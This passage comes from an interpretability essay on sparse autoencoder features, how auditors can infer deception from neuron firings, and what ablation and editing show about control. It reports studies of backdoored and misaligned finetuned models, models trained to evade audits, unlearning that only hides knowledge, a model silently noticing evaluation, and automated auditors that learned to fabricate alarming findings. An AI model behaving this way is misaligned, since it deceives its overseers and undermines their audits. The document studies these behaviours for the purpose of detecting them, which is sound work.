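Some features fail to respond to things that clearly belong to their category, which makes it harder to say that they stand for that category. Bricken and colleagues had seen a mild case, in which their Arabic feature did not fire on the prefix "al-" but another Arabic feature did. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied the problem systematically in *A is for Absorption*. They used first letters because no one disputes which words start with "S".

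One feature from the fourth layer of Gemma-2-2B seemed to detect words starting with "S", but it did not fire on "short". A simple classifier trained on the layer's activations still correctly classified "short" as starting with "S", and the model could also identify its first letter. Another feature, which responded to variants of the word "short", supplied this information instead. Its direction overlapped with the classifier's direction for "starts with S" about a fifth as much as the first feature's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so its contribution was similar. When Chanin and colleagues switched this second feature off, the model became much worse at naming the first letter of "short". After they removed the overlap from its direction, switching it off made little difference.

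They call this feature absorption, and it happens for the same reason as the cat feature: it lowers the penalty. Let $p$ and $q$ be perpendicular directions of length 1, with $p$ for "starts with S" and $q$ for the word "short". With one feature for each direction, "short" activates both at strength 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. If the "short" feature instead has the direction $(p + q)/\sqrt{2}$, it can reconstruct $p + q$ alone at strength $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Since "short" always starts with "S", this never causes an error, so training favors turning off the "starts with S" feature on that word.

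Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data containing four perpendicular directions. The autoencoder recovered all four when they were active independently. But when one direction could be active only if a second, more general one was, the feature for the general direction stopped activating whenever the specific one was present. They found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model autoencoders they tested, and changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

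The "S" feature thus stands for something like "starts with S, but isn't 'short'". Like "cat or car", this describes what activates the feature but doesn't explain why the boundary is there. The model itself treats "short" as a word that starts with "S", so the boundary comes from the autoencoder's loss. Splitting is less of a problem, because each resulting feature can still be easy to describe as a category. In another of the same model's autoencoders, for example, one feature responded to capital "L" and another to lower-case "L".

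### Autoencoders on random transformers

If an autoencoder's features reveal categories that the model learned in training, the autoencoder should find far fewer of them in an untrained model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They fitted autoencoders to the trained models, to the same models before any training, and to copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of similar size. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random vectors in place of its tokens.

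A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the right ones. In many settings, features from random and trained models scored about the same, especially in the larger models. The control scored close to chance. By several measures, the autoencoder also rebuilt the activations of random and trained models with similar accuracy.

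Part of the explanation may be that text is already sparse, because most words are rare. If a token's initial vector is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying by a random matrix gives $Wx = (WD)z$. This changes the directions but keeps the sparse list $z$, so an autoencoder can still recover it. Small experiments by Heap and colleagues also suggested that random layers with a nonlinearity can make activations look sparser than they were. Heap and colleagues did not determine which effect matters more.

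In a random network, a feature that fires only on the word "nature" passes the shared-property test perfectly but fails the selection test, because training did not select the weights that produce it. A high describability score therefore shows that the inputs share a property, but not that the model learned to group them.

The result alarmed some people, who compared it in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, to a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead salmon. Several commenters replied that the scoring was at fault. An autoencoder trained on a random model still finds features for single tokens, which are the easiest to describe, and one commenter noted that all three random-model examples they saw in the paper's appendix were single-token features. Bricken and colleagues had also run a version of the test in 2023, using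 shuffled weights, and found many single-token features and others that fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code.

Heap and colleagues' own data support this reply. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Entropy is 0 bits for a feature that fires on one token and 3 bits for one that fires equally on eight. In trained models it rose in later layers, as expected if the features became more abstract. In random models it was generally lower and did not show the same rise. Heap and colleagues accept that autoencoders may capture more from trained models, and claim only that the average scores do not reflect this.

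A stricter version of the test keeps the trained model and randomises part of the autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that an autoencoder whose directions had to stay close to their random starting points scored 0.88 for describability, compared with 0.90 for a normal one. But the directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which allows a turn of almost 37°. In the 2,304 dimensions of this model's residual stream, the cosine similarity between two random directions is typically only about 0.02 in size, so the directions could still learn a lot within that limit.

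Fixing the directions completely had a larger effect. One type of autoencoder then explained 58% of the variation in the activations, down from the usual 85%. When the researchers instead fixed the encoder, so that random weights determined which contexts could activate each feature, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. The fixed versions still did nearly as well as the normal ones on a test of how well the best single feature tracked a concept such as sentiment. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, almost any concept will match some feature by chance.

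Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them common. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of features for each input, recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well with mostly the wrong patterns. Korznikov and colleagues use this result to criticize how researchers evaluate autoencoders, without passing judgment on the method itself.

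The best evidence that some learned features belong to the model comes from their effects on its output. An autoencoder is trained only on activations, not on what the rest of the network does with them. Bricken and colleagues found that the Arabic feature raises the probability of Arabic characters, and the training objective could not have produced that match between the text the feature responds to and the text it makes more likely. A random model provides no comparable evidence, since its outputs make no sense whether or not a feature is active.

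### Choosing between dictionaries

Autoencoders have found patterns that are much easier to describe than the neurons of a small language model, and some of these patterns have effects that fit their descriptions. For the Arabic feature, studying patterns instead of neurons answers the question of whether the unit stands for one category. But whether an autoencoder has a feature for "cat", "blue square" or "starts with S" can depend on the size of its dictionary and on the penalty. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, which fits pluralism about decomposition.

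A list of directions may not suit some structure. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) explores features that need several dimensions and can't be split into simpler ones. For example, language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle. A dictionary can assign a feature to each day, but Olah points out that if midnight on Tuesday lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, the representation may be continuous, and dividing it into seven directions would then be somewhat arbitrary.

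Apollo Research's *activation space interpretability may be doomed* points out more generally that a method that looks only at activations is likely to find features that explain their statistics, which may not be the features the model uses in its computations. In the example with two neurons, we can't tell from the statistics whether (1, 1) is a cat or a car plus a teapot, but we can tell by applying the use test to a direction instead of a neuron. If a later unit computes $\text{ReLU}(n_1 + n_2 - 1)$ and raises the score for "cat", the network uses that pattern as a category.

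Even the use test may not select a single dictionary. Suppose a layer represents a thousand animals, each as a sum of fifty attributes such as size and furriness. A circuit that compares sizes is simple to describe with a dictionary of attributes, but takes a thousand small connections to describe with a dictionary of animals. A circuit that recalls a fact about cats takes one connection to describe with the dictionary of animals and fifty with the dictionary of attributes. If both circuits read the same layer, "cat" and "large" are both categories for the network, and a dictionary that included both animals and attributes would describe every animal twice.

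## What an auditor can infer when a unit fires

Auditors examine a model to find out whether it has dangerous or hidden behaviour. So far they have mostly read what the model writes, but this may become less informative. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as one reason to inspect activations directly. Auditors who do so have to decide what to conclude when a neuron or learned feature activates strongly.

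Suppose researchers have labelled a unit "deception", but it also responds to fiction. If the unit fires while a model is advising a customer, the model may be processing deception, or the customer may have asked for a short story. An auditor who infers deception whenever the unit fires will sometimes be wrong, and needs to know how often.

### Reverse inference in brain imaging

Neuroscientists have faced the same problem. In a typical imaging experiment, researchers start with a mental process such as fear, give volunteers a task that induces it, and use a scanner to see which brain regions become more active. Researchers often then reason in the other direction. For example, if they see activity in one of those regions while volunteers watch a political advertisement, they conclude that the advertisement frightened the volunteers.

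The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack's 2006 paper *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* examines reverse inference, which means inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region. This inference is logically valid only if the region is active during that process and no other, and most regions take part in many processes. Poldrack used a database of experiments to estimate how well activity in Broca's area, a region long associated with language, indicates that someone is using language. Activity there was about 2.3 times as likely in language experiments as in others. If language use was as likely as not beforehand, seeing the activity raises its probability to about 69%. Poldrack suggested improving such inferences by finding regions that respond more selectively or by starting with better reasons to expect the process.

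Auditors of neural networks have an easier job than neuroscientists in some respects. They can record a unit's activation on millions of texts and repeat any measurement exactly, so they can measure error rates that neuroscientists have to estimate from other people's experiments. The same logic applies in both fields, though, and Barez and colleagues warn that researchers still need to consider what they can legitimately conclude from finding information inside a network.

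### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Deception occurs in 1 of every 1,000 transcripts. A unit fires on 90% of the deceptive transcripts and, because it also responds to fiction, on 5% of the rest. Let $D$ mean that a transcript is deceptive and $F$ that the unit fires on it. Bayes' rule gives the probability of deception after a firing:

$$P(D \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(F \mid D)\,P(D) + P(F \mid \text{not } D)\,P(\text{not } D)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 0.018$$

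When the unit fires, the transcript is deceptive about 1.8% of the time. Of 100,000 transcripts, 100 are deceptive, and the unit fires on 90 of them. It also fires on 4,995 of the other 99,900, so only 90 of its 5,085 firings involve deception.

The unit is 18 times as likely to fire on a deceptive transcript as on any other, which makes it far more selective than Broca's area is for language. The probability that a transcript is deceptive when the unit fires is low because deception is rare. If an investigator already had reason to think a particular transcript had a one-in-five chance of being deceptive, the same firing would raise the probability to 82%.

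Suppose the auditor adds a check for fiction that cuts the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.1%. That leaves about 100 false alarms and the 90 correct ones, so about 47% of the remaining firings indicate deception. An auditor who believed the unit responded only to deception would have no reason to run this check, so it matters a good deal whether researchers have found the unit's other triggers.

The check could also discard real cases of deception, because a model can deceive someone during a story or a role play. If it discarded a third of the 90 deceptive transcripts on which the unit fired, 60 would remain. About 38% of the firings that passed the check would then come from deceptive transcripts, and the auditor would miss 40 deceptive transcripts instead of 10.

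Even the 5% depends on what people use the model for, so it is not a fixed property of the unit.

| Kind of transcript | Share of non-deceptive transcripts | Share on which the unit fires |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 10% | 49% |
| Everything else | 90% | 0.11% |

If the same model runs in a coding tool where 0.1% of transcripts are fiction and deception is as common as before, an auditor who makes no extra check can expect about 36% of the unit's firings to indicate deception. In a story-writing app where 80% of transcripts are fiction, that share is about 0.2%. A false-alarm rate measured on one mixture of text would mislead an auditor in both settings.

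### Deciding what counts as deception

Measuring the 90% requires first sorting transcripts into deceptive and non-deceptive ones. Williams and colleagues point out that sorting them takes a definition of deception, and that the usual definitions refer to states of mind. On a standard philosophical view, to deceive is to intentionally cause another agent to form a false belief. To lie is to make a false statement that one does not believe. A model that gives the wrong dose of a medicine by mistake, or plays a con artist at a user's request, has neither deceived nor lied.

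A unit that responds to both deception and fiction might stand for a single category. Liars and storytellers both say false things that they don't believe, and a unit that tracks this could be useful to a language model. If so, the unit's inputs would share a property, but the unit would still be a poor detector of deception because it also fires on fiction. An auditor learns little from finding that a unit is monosemantic unless its one concept is the one the audit is about.

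A unit might also respond to deception as a topic. For example, a model that warns a customer about a fraudulent email has to represent the fraud. Williams and colleagues note that philosophers distinguish a proposition from someone's attitude to it. Believing that the house is on fire is different from intending to set it on fire. Similarly, a model could represent "the customer believes something false" as a mistake to correct or as a result to bring about. An auditor could not use a unit that fired in both cases to tell an honest adviser from a dishonest one.

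People disagree about whether current models have beliefs and intentions. One response is to weaken the definition of deception, so that a model deceives if it persistently gives misleading answers where users will predictably misunderstand them. People could then sort the transcripts by their effects. The unit's firing would help predict whether a transcript is deceptive, but would no longer be part of what makes it deceptive.

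The alternative is to look for something in the network that works like a belief. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on a language model's activations to predict whether statements were true, and claimed in their title that the model's internal state "knows when it's lying". The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann found that such classifiers generalised poorly to new kinds of statement. They also objected that a state carrying information about truth is a belief only if the system uses it to produce behaviour that suits its content. Marks and Tegmark responded with better datasets and with interventions that tested whether the states affected the model's output. Herrmann and Levinstein have since proposed four criteria for belief, which a state can meet to varying degrees. An auditor who accepts this may have to report that a model's state was somewhat belief-like, even if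 the reader wants a yes-or-no answer about whether the model lied.

An auditor who correctly finds that a circuit conceals information still doesn't know whether anything is wrong. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that withhold information. The first detects regulators' tests and hides an ability to write malware, the second suppresses the home addresses of public figures, and the third withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and sends them to emergency care. Developers should presumably remove only the first.

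### Neurons as detectors of harmful text

In the second part of their November 2026 study, Shone and Dunlap tested how well neurons in open-weight models work as detectors without any further training or labelled examples. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activated each one most, automatic descriptions of those passages, and J-lens readings of the words each neuron promotes.

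They compared the chosen neurons with three other ways of finding harmful text: searching for keywords, searching for text similar to a given example or description, and running classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than both kinds of search but usually not as well as the classifiers. (Their output vectors also steered the models about as well as trained methods did.)

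This ordering makes sense because a keyword search for "explosive" finds both instructions and news reports, while a neuron in a later layer receives input that already contains a good deal of context. A classifier has the further advantage that its training examples can include harmless text that closely resembles harmful text. In the worked example, training a classifier on labelled stories would keep it from flagging fiction, but nobody has trained the neuron to do this.

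For a well-known kind of harm with plenty of examples, an auditor should therefore probably use a classifier. Neurons are more attractive when examples are scarce, which is common with hidden behaviour. It's less clear how far the result extends to deception. A person can usually tell whether a text is harmful by reading it, but may need information from outside the text to tell whether it is deceptive.

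### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An auditor can avoid some of the trouble with mixed units by comparing a model before and after finetuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. If a unit responded to fiction before finetuning and still does afterwards, that alone can't explain a change in how it responds to the same text.

Shone and Dunlap took finetuned models that researchers had deliberately given a fault and compared each neuron with the same neuron in the base model. Some models had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general, or subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from another model's seemingly unrelated output. They found that finetuning tends to reuse neurons for the functions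 they already had, so an auditor's description of a neuron in the base model should often remain valid after finetuning.

They then ran a blind audit, whose numbers appear in a Chinese press report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). It used 68 finetuned models, 63 of them from public sources. Fifty-eight had a hidden behaviour and ten were clean. Some of the 58 had learned false facts, some exploited loopholes in how they were graded, and some played a word game in which the model gives hints about a secret word but never says it or admits to it. Claude Opus 5.5 audited each of the 58 three times with each of three sets of tools, without knowing what any model had learned.

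| Tools available to the auditor | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs only | 40% |
| Outputs, and pushing the model along the directions that finetuning changed most | 61% |
| Both of these, and neuron readings | 75% |

One model generated text about Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the model's outputs, yet the auditor with neuron readings identified the behaviour all three times. This is strong evidence that neuron readings can reveal behaviour that ordinary testing misses.

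But these percentages are hit rates, which cover only models that had a hidden behaviour. The ten clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the auditor had cleared all ten, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 26%. Hidden behaviours were also present in 85% of the models tested, which is probably far more than elsewhere. If one public model in 100 had a hidden behaviour, and an auditor caught 75% of those models with a false-alarm rate of 5%, only about 13% of the models it flagged would have one.

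Another copy of Claude Opus 5.5 judged the results by comparing them with a description of each model's training, an answer key that auditors don't have in a real audit.

### When the unit stays silent

In the worked example, the unit stays silent on 94,915 of the 100,000 transcripts, and ten of those are deceptive. Silence therefore lowers the probability of deception, which was already low, from 0.1% to about 0.01%. This calculation assumes that the unit fires on 90% of deceptive transcripts, whatever the kind of deception. If it responds well to lies about facts but fires on only 5% of transcripts in which the model misleads by leaving things out, its silence is no evidence against misleading omissions, because it is just as likely to stay silent when nothing is wrong.

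A network can also represent a concept with many units at once. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, it took between 44 and 273 neurons, according to 新智元. An auditor who watched only one of them could easily see it stay inactive while the model used the fact. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so watching a group of them is more promising.

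The same mistake can happen with a whole model. Unlearning is training meant to remove something from a model, such as hazardous knowledge, and developers often judge its success by whether the model now fails a test. Shone and Dunlap examined public models trained to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Of 23 such models, 14 still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had been able to answer before. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports a separate controlled study in which standard tests suggested that a model had forgotten, but different questions and strategic prompts suggested that it had not.

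If a unit stops firing on a subject, the model may have lost its knowledge of that subject, or later training may have altered one route to that knowledge and left others intact.

Watching several units can reduce misses but increase false alarms. If two units each fire on 90% of deceptive transcripts and 5% of the others, as in the example, and their errors are independent, an alarm that sounds when either fires catches 99% of deceptive transcripts but also sounds on almost 10% of the others. An alarm that sounds only when both fire catches 81% and sounds on only 0.25% of the others, so about 24% of its alarms are correct. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because if both units respond to fiction, the second adds little.

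SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) describes GAVEL, a system that combines narrow elements, such as "create content" and "personal information", in logical rules that pick out a specific threat such as phishing, rather than relying on a broad label such as "cybercrime". Mixed units would be less of a problem here if their stray triggers differed. If a unit responded to both personal information and recipes, for example, a recipe would rarely set off a rule that also required several unrelated signs.

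### Labels on rare inputs

Auditors care most about unusual situations. A model may behave well in almost every conversation and badly in one that gives it access to a company's bank account and no sign that anyone is watching. But researchers usually derive a unit's label from ordinary text, a weakness testingthewaters pointed out in the recent neuron studies.

A label can score well overall even if it omits a rare trigger, such as "Tornado" in the Colorado neuron that Tigges and colleagues describe. Each trigger's share of the firings can also change from one set of texts to another. Suppose that on ordinary text 98% of a unit's firings come from the trigger in its label and 2% from another trigger. If that other trigger is 100 times as common in the texts an auditor examines, it will account for about two-thirds of the firings there.

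Auditing is harder when developers have trained a model to resist it. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) cites AuditBench, a benchmark on which current auditing systems largely failed against such models. Those systems may not have relied on neurons, but an auditor still can't assume that a hit rate measured on cooperative test models will hold for a model trained to avoid detection.

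### What an audit report should say about a unit

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) treats describing a component and validating the description as separate steps. Before validation, a description such as the label "deception" is only a hypothesis. For each unit that supports a conclusion, an audit report should give readers enough evidence to judge whether the hypothesis has survived testing.

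An auditor's account of a unit should begin with every known trigger, including any that seem irrelevant to the audit. *NeuronScope* (2026) presents a method in which several AI agents separate a neuron's triggers and repeatedly revise their descriptions by checking them against its activations. In three open language models, these descriptions predicted activations better than those written in one pass. The account should also list the words the unit promotes, because a description of its inputs can omit them. The automatic description of the "John" neuron's inputs, for example, did not mention John.

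The report should then state how often the unit fires on each kind of text, at a threshold chosen before the audit, and how many examples were used to calculate each figure. Small samples are a serious limitation when the behaviour is rare. If a unit doesn't fire on any of 1,000 harmless transcripts, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.3%. At that rate, the probability of deception after a firing in the worked example would fall to about 23%. A claim that the rate is below 0.1% would need about 3,000 harmless transcripts without a false alarm.

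Readers also need to know how many units the auditor checked. Suppose the auditor checks 1,000 units with alarming labels, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If their errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one will fire on a harmless transcript. A report that mentions only the unit that fired will look much more convincing than it should.

An auditor should test the unit on texts from more than one source, because the apparent meaning of BERT's neurons changed between datasets. The texts should include cases that resemble the audited situation. For a deception unit, these might be stories about liars, warnings about fraud, honest mistakes, and role play that users asked for. The auditor should also report which kinds of text nobody has tried.

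An auditor needs causal evidence to claim that the model was using what the unit represents, because a good detector may have no influence on the behaviour it detects. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering. They built one direction from six questions that Anthropic had used in earlier work on detecting models with backdoors, but steering along it worked no better than steering in random directions. A reliable correlation may be enough for an alarm that only flags transcripts for people to read. But to report that a model was processing deception, an auditor should at least show that intervening on the unit changes the deceptive behaviour.

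An auditor learns more from a different method than from another reading of a similar unit. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. One copy of a model turned activations into written descriptions, and another rebuilt the activations from those descriptions. The descriptions indicated that Claude sometimes believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The training didn't explicitly reward accurate descriptions, so the researchers checked this finding by varying the prompts and using other interpretability techniques.

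These checks matter even more when the auditor is a language model. Rosu and Wang trained automated auditors by rewarding them for alarming results or for identifying a planted behaviour. The auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they had not established. Rewarding the better of two investigations of the same model worked better, but Rosu and Wang still needed to include models with nothing to find so that false alarms stayed low. An auditor that exaggerates could easily raise a false alarm about a unit with several triggers, because almost any firing can support a worrying story if the report omits the innocent causes.

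With this information, an auditor can make a falsifiable claim. Barez and colleagues note that recent work has urged the field to make such claims. For example, "The model was processing deception" is much harder to test than a statement that the unit fired on a transcript that was not fiction, that about 47% of such firings in a comparable set of transcripts involved deception under a stated definition, and that nobody has tested the unit on conversations in languages other than English.

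## What changing a unit shows about control

Researchers who change a unit and see the model behave differently often say that the unit controls the behaviour. *These neurons control territorial claims*, by Benson, includes a map of which country Qwen3.5-4B names as the owner of various regions. Visitors can turn 14 individual neurons up or down and watch the flags on the map change.

A title like Benson's can be read as saying that these neurons influence what the model writes about territory, or that someone who can adjust them can decide what the model writes. The second claim requires much more, because the person has to be able to predict the result, get it without unwanted changes elsewhere, and rely on it in situations nobody has tried.

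### Ablation and forced activation

Ablation can show that a unit was necessary for some behaviour on the inputs tested. Forced activation, which means setting the unit to a high value, can show that the unit is enough to produce a behaviour under the conditions tested. Neither shows that the unit has a single function, because the same unit may also contribute to other behaviours.

In the imaginary example, the cat unit adds the mixed neuron's activation $a$ to a fur neuron's activation, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with zero. The car unit does the same with a wheel neuron. Suppose a researcher sets $a$ by hand.

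| Value of $a$ | Picture of a car | Picture of a cat | Blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ablated) | car 0, cat 0 | car 0, cat 0 | car 0, cat 0 |
| 1 (its normal level) | car 1, cat 0 | car 0, cat 1 | car 0, cat 0 |
| 2 (above its normal range) | car 2, cat 1 | car 1, cat 2 | car 1, cat 1 |

A researcher who ablated the neuron only on pictures of cars would conclude that it is for recognising cars. At its normal level the neuron has no effect on a blank picture, so it isn't enough by itself. At twice that level it raises both units in every picture, which makes it look like a detector of "cat or car", but this effect never occurs when the network runs normally.

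The *Neuron Persona Library* tested each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B by forcing its activation up and then down, asking the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. For example, it answered "I am a smallpox virus" when the activation of one neuron in layer 7 was forced up.

This result doesn't show that the neuron's job is to make the model think it is a virus. The researchers first added a vector 1.25 times as long as the residual stream typically was at that layer, and reduced it only if the reply was incoherent, whereas in normal use thousands of neurons write to the stream together. Under strong pushes, about a third of replies also changed when the only difference was which other prompts were in the same batch. The clearest personas were more stable, and 536 of the 580 that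 were rerun appeared in all three batch arrangements. But the researchers used only one question, so even a stable persona may not appear in any other conversation.

Such a result lacks a comparison until someone measures how often a random vector of the same length also produces a persona. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends testing each finding against an explicit alternative. For a claim about one neuron, the obvious alternative is that any equally large disturbance would have had the same effect.

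### One unit with two concepts, and one concept in two contexts

Suppose that direction $A$ in the residual stream makes a model's writing more apologetic and direction $B$ makes it more formal. Both directions have length 1 and are perpendicular. An engineer wants the model to apologise less when it answers customers' complaints, and finds a neuron that fires on complaints with activation 2. Its output vector is $0.6A + 0.5B$, so it adds

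$$2\,(0.6A + 0.5B) = 1.2A + 1.0B$$

Ablating the neuron removes 1.2 of $A$ and 1.0 of $B$. The replies should become less apologetic, as the engineer wanted, but also less formal.

Suppose instead that the neuron's output vector is $0.6A$ and that it fires at 2 on both complaints and letters of condolence. Ablating it doesn't change formality, but it makes the condolences less apologetic too.

| Neuron | Change on complaints | Change on condolences |
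|---|---|---|
| Writes $0.6A + 0.5B$, fires on complaints | −1.2 of $A$, −1.0 of $B$ | None |
| Writes $0.6A$, fires on both | −1.2 of $A$ | −1.2 of $A$ |

An engineer who measured only apologies in replies to complaints would see the same result from both neurons. To tell them apart, the engineer would have to measure both qualities in both kinds of text. The "John" neuron is a real example close to the second row, because switching it off should make "John" less likely for the password cracker as well as for the Gospel author.

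A small change in formality doesn't prove that the neuron writes two concepts, because their directions may overlap. If the directions for apology ($A$) and formality ($B$) have a dot product of 0.2, a neuron that writes only $1.2A$ also adds 0.24 along $B$. Later layers might also make apologetic text more formal. The engineer can check by ablating the neuron and adding $1.2A$ back. If formality recovers, $A$ was responsible for it, but if it stays low, the neuron was supplying $B$ separately.

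The two neurons need different repairs. For the first, the engineer can change the output vector to $0.5B$, which removes the apologies and keeps the formality. For the second, any change to the output vector would also affect the condolences, because the neuron adds the same vector in both contexts. The engineer would have to change when the neuron fires, for example by adjusting its input weights so that it no longer responds to complaints.

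Ablating a gated neuron can have another side effect, because its activation can be negative. If the first neuron has an activation of −2 on legal documents, it subtracts $1.2A + 1.0B$ there. Ablating it would then make the legal documents more apologetic and more formal, the opposite of the effect on complaints. The effect also depends on which neutral value the engineer chooses. If the neuron's average activation is 0.5 and the engineer fixes it at that value instead of zero, the ablation removes only $0.9A$ and $0.75B$ from the complaints, and adds a little of both to texts where the neuron's activation was zero.

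### Redundancy and compensation

An ablation with no effect is weak evidence that a unit does nothing. Suppose two neurons each add 1 to a signal, and a later unit responds fully once the signal reaches 1. Ablating one neuron leaves the response unchanged, but ablating both eliminates it. A researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Testing every pair isn't practical, since Llama-3.1-8B's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons form about 105 billion pairs.

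In compensation, unlike redundancy, another component changes its output when the first one is missing. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They gave it prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what a layer's output adds directly to the score of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much ablating the layer changes that score when every later layer can react.

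For most layers and prompts, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation can also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Some later MLP layers that normally lower the score of the leading answer also lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables units and would have given an obvious reason for backups to develop.

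Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in ordinary text. They ablated single attention heads, which are the parallel parts of an attention layer. They define self-repair as the gap between the change in the correct token's score and the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. In Pythia-1B and other models, they found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete on average. It also varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the score rose after the ablation.

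Part of the repair requires no backup at all. Before computing the final scores, a transformer divides the stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a component usually shortens the stream, so the factor falls to some $S'$ and everything that remains counts for more. Rushing and Nanda derive the change in the correct token's score as

$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

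where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If the score was 15, the direct effect falls by 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the result is $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. A rescaling of 2% has hidden more than half of the loss. They estimate that this mechanism may account for about 30% of self-repair. Its strength depends on the kind of ablation, and for one head in the last layer, zeroing the output could raise the correct token's score even when the head had been helping.

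These experiments concern attention layers and heads, and a single MLP neuron usually contributes much less to the length of the residual stream vector. The same rescaling still applies to the neuron, though, and later layers can also change their output when it is removed. An ablation therefore measures how well the model performs without the unit, which may differ considerably from what the unit contributes when present.

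### Facts spread over many neurons

Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. The model recalls a fact through several paths, and researchers can interpret those paths, so a fact can be spread out and still be interpretable.

A single neuron can influence a model's answer but seldom controls it. Suppose the right answer leads its nearest rival by 3 points, which makes it about 20 times as likely, and many neurons each contribute 0.1 to that lead. Switching one off reduces the lead to 2.9, and the right answer is still about 18 times as likely. Eliminating the lead means switching off 30 neurons, or 75 if the rest of the model makes up 60% of each loss, as in Rushing and Nanda's example.

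Control is more plausible with a group of neurons than with a single one. In the subject-verb agreement tests by Arora and colleagues, a small circuit of neurons was enough to control the model's choice of verb. But changing a larger group also has more side effects. If each of 100 neurons has one other trigger, an engineer who ablates them all to remove a single fact has to check up to 100 other kinds of text.

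### Locating a fact and editing it

In 2023, the leading methods for editing facts in a model were guided by the seemingly natural assumption that one should first find where the model stores a fact before changing it. One such method, ROME, changes one weight matrix in an MLP layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly.

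To locate each fact, they used causal tracing. For example, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city where the Space Needle stands. After the researchers added random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", the probability fell to 0.001. They then copied the original activations of a few neighbouring layers back into the noisy run. The tracing effect of those layers is

$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

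If the copy raised the probability to 0.5, the effect would be 0.54. The researchers then used ROME to edit different layers in turn to make the model give a false answer, and tested whether the edit worked better in layers with larger tracing effects.

A larger tracing effect did not predict a more successful edit. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

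These percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation that tracing could have predicted probably came from failures at that layer. But the result also held for other measures of success and other editing methods. When Hase and colleagues tried to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

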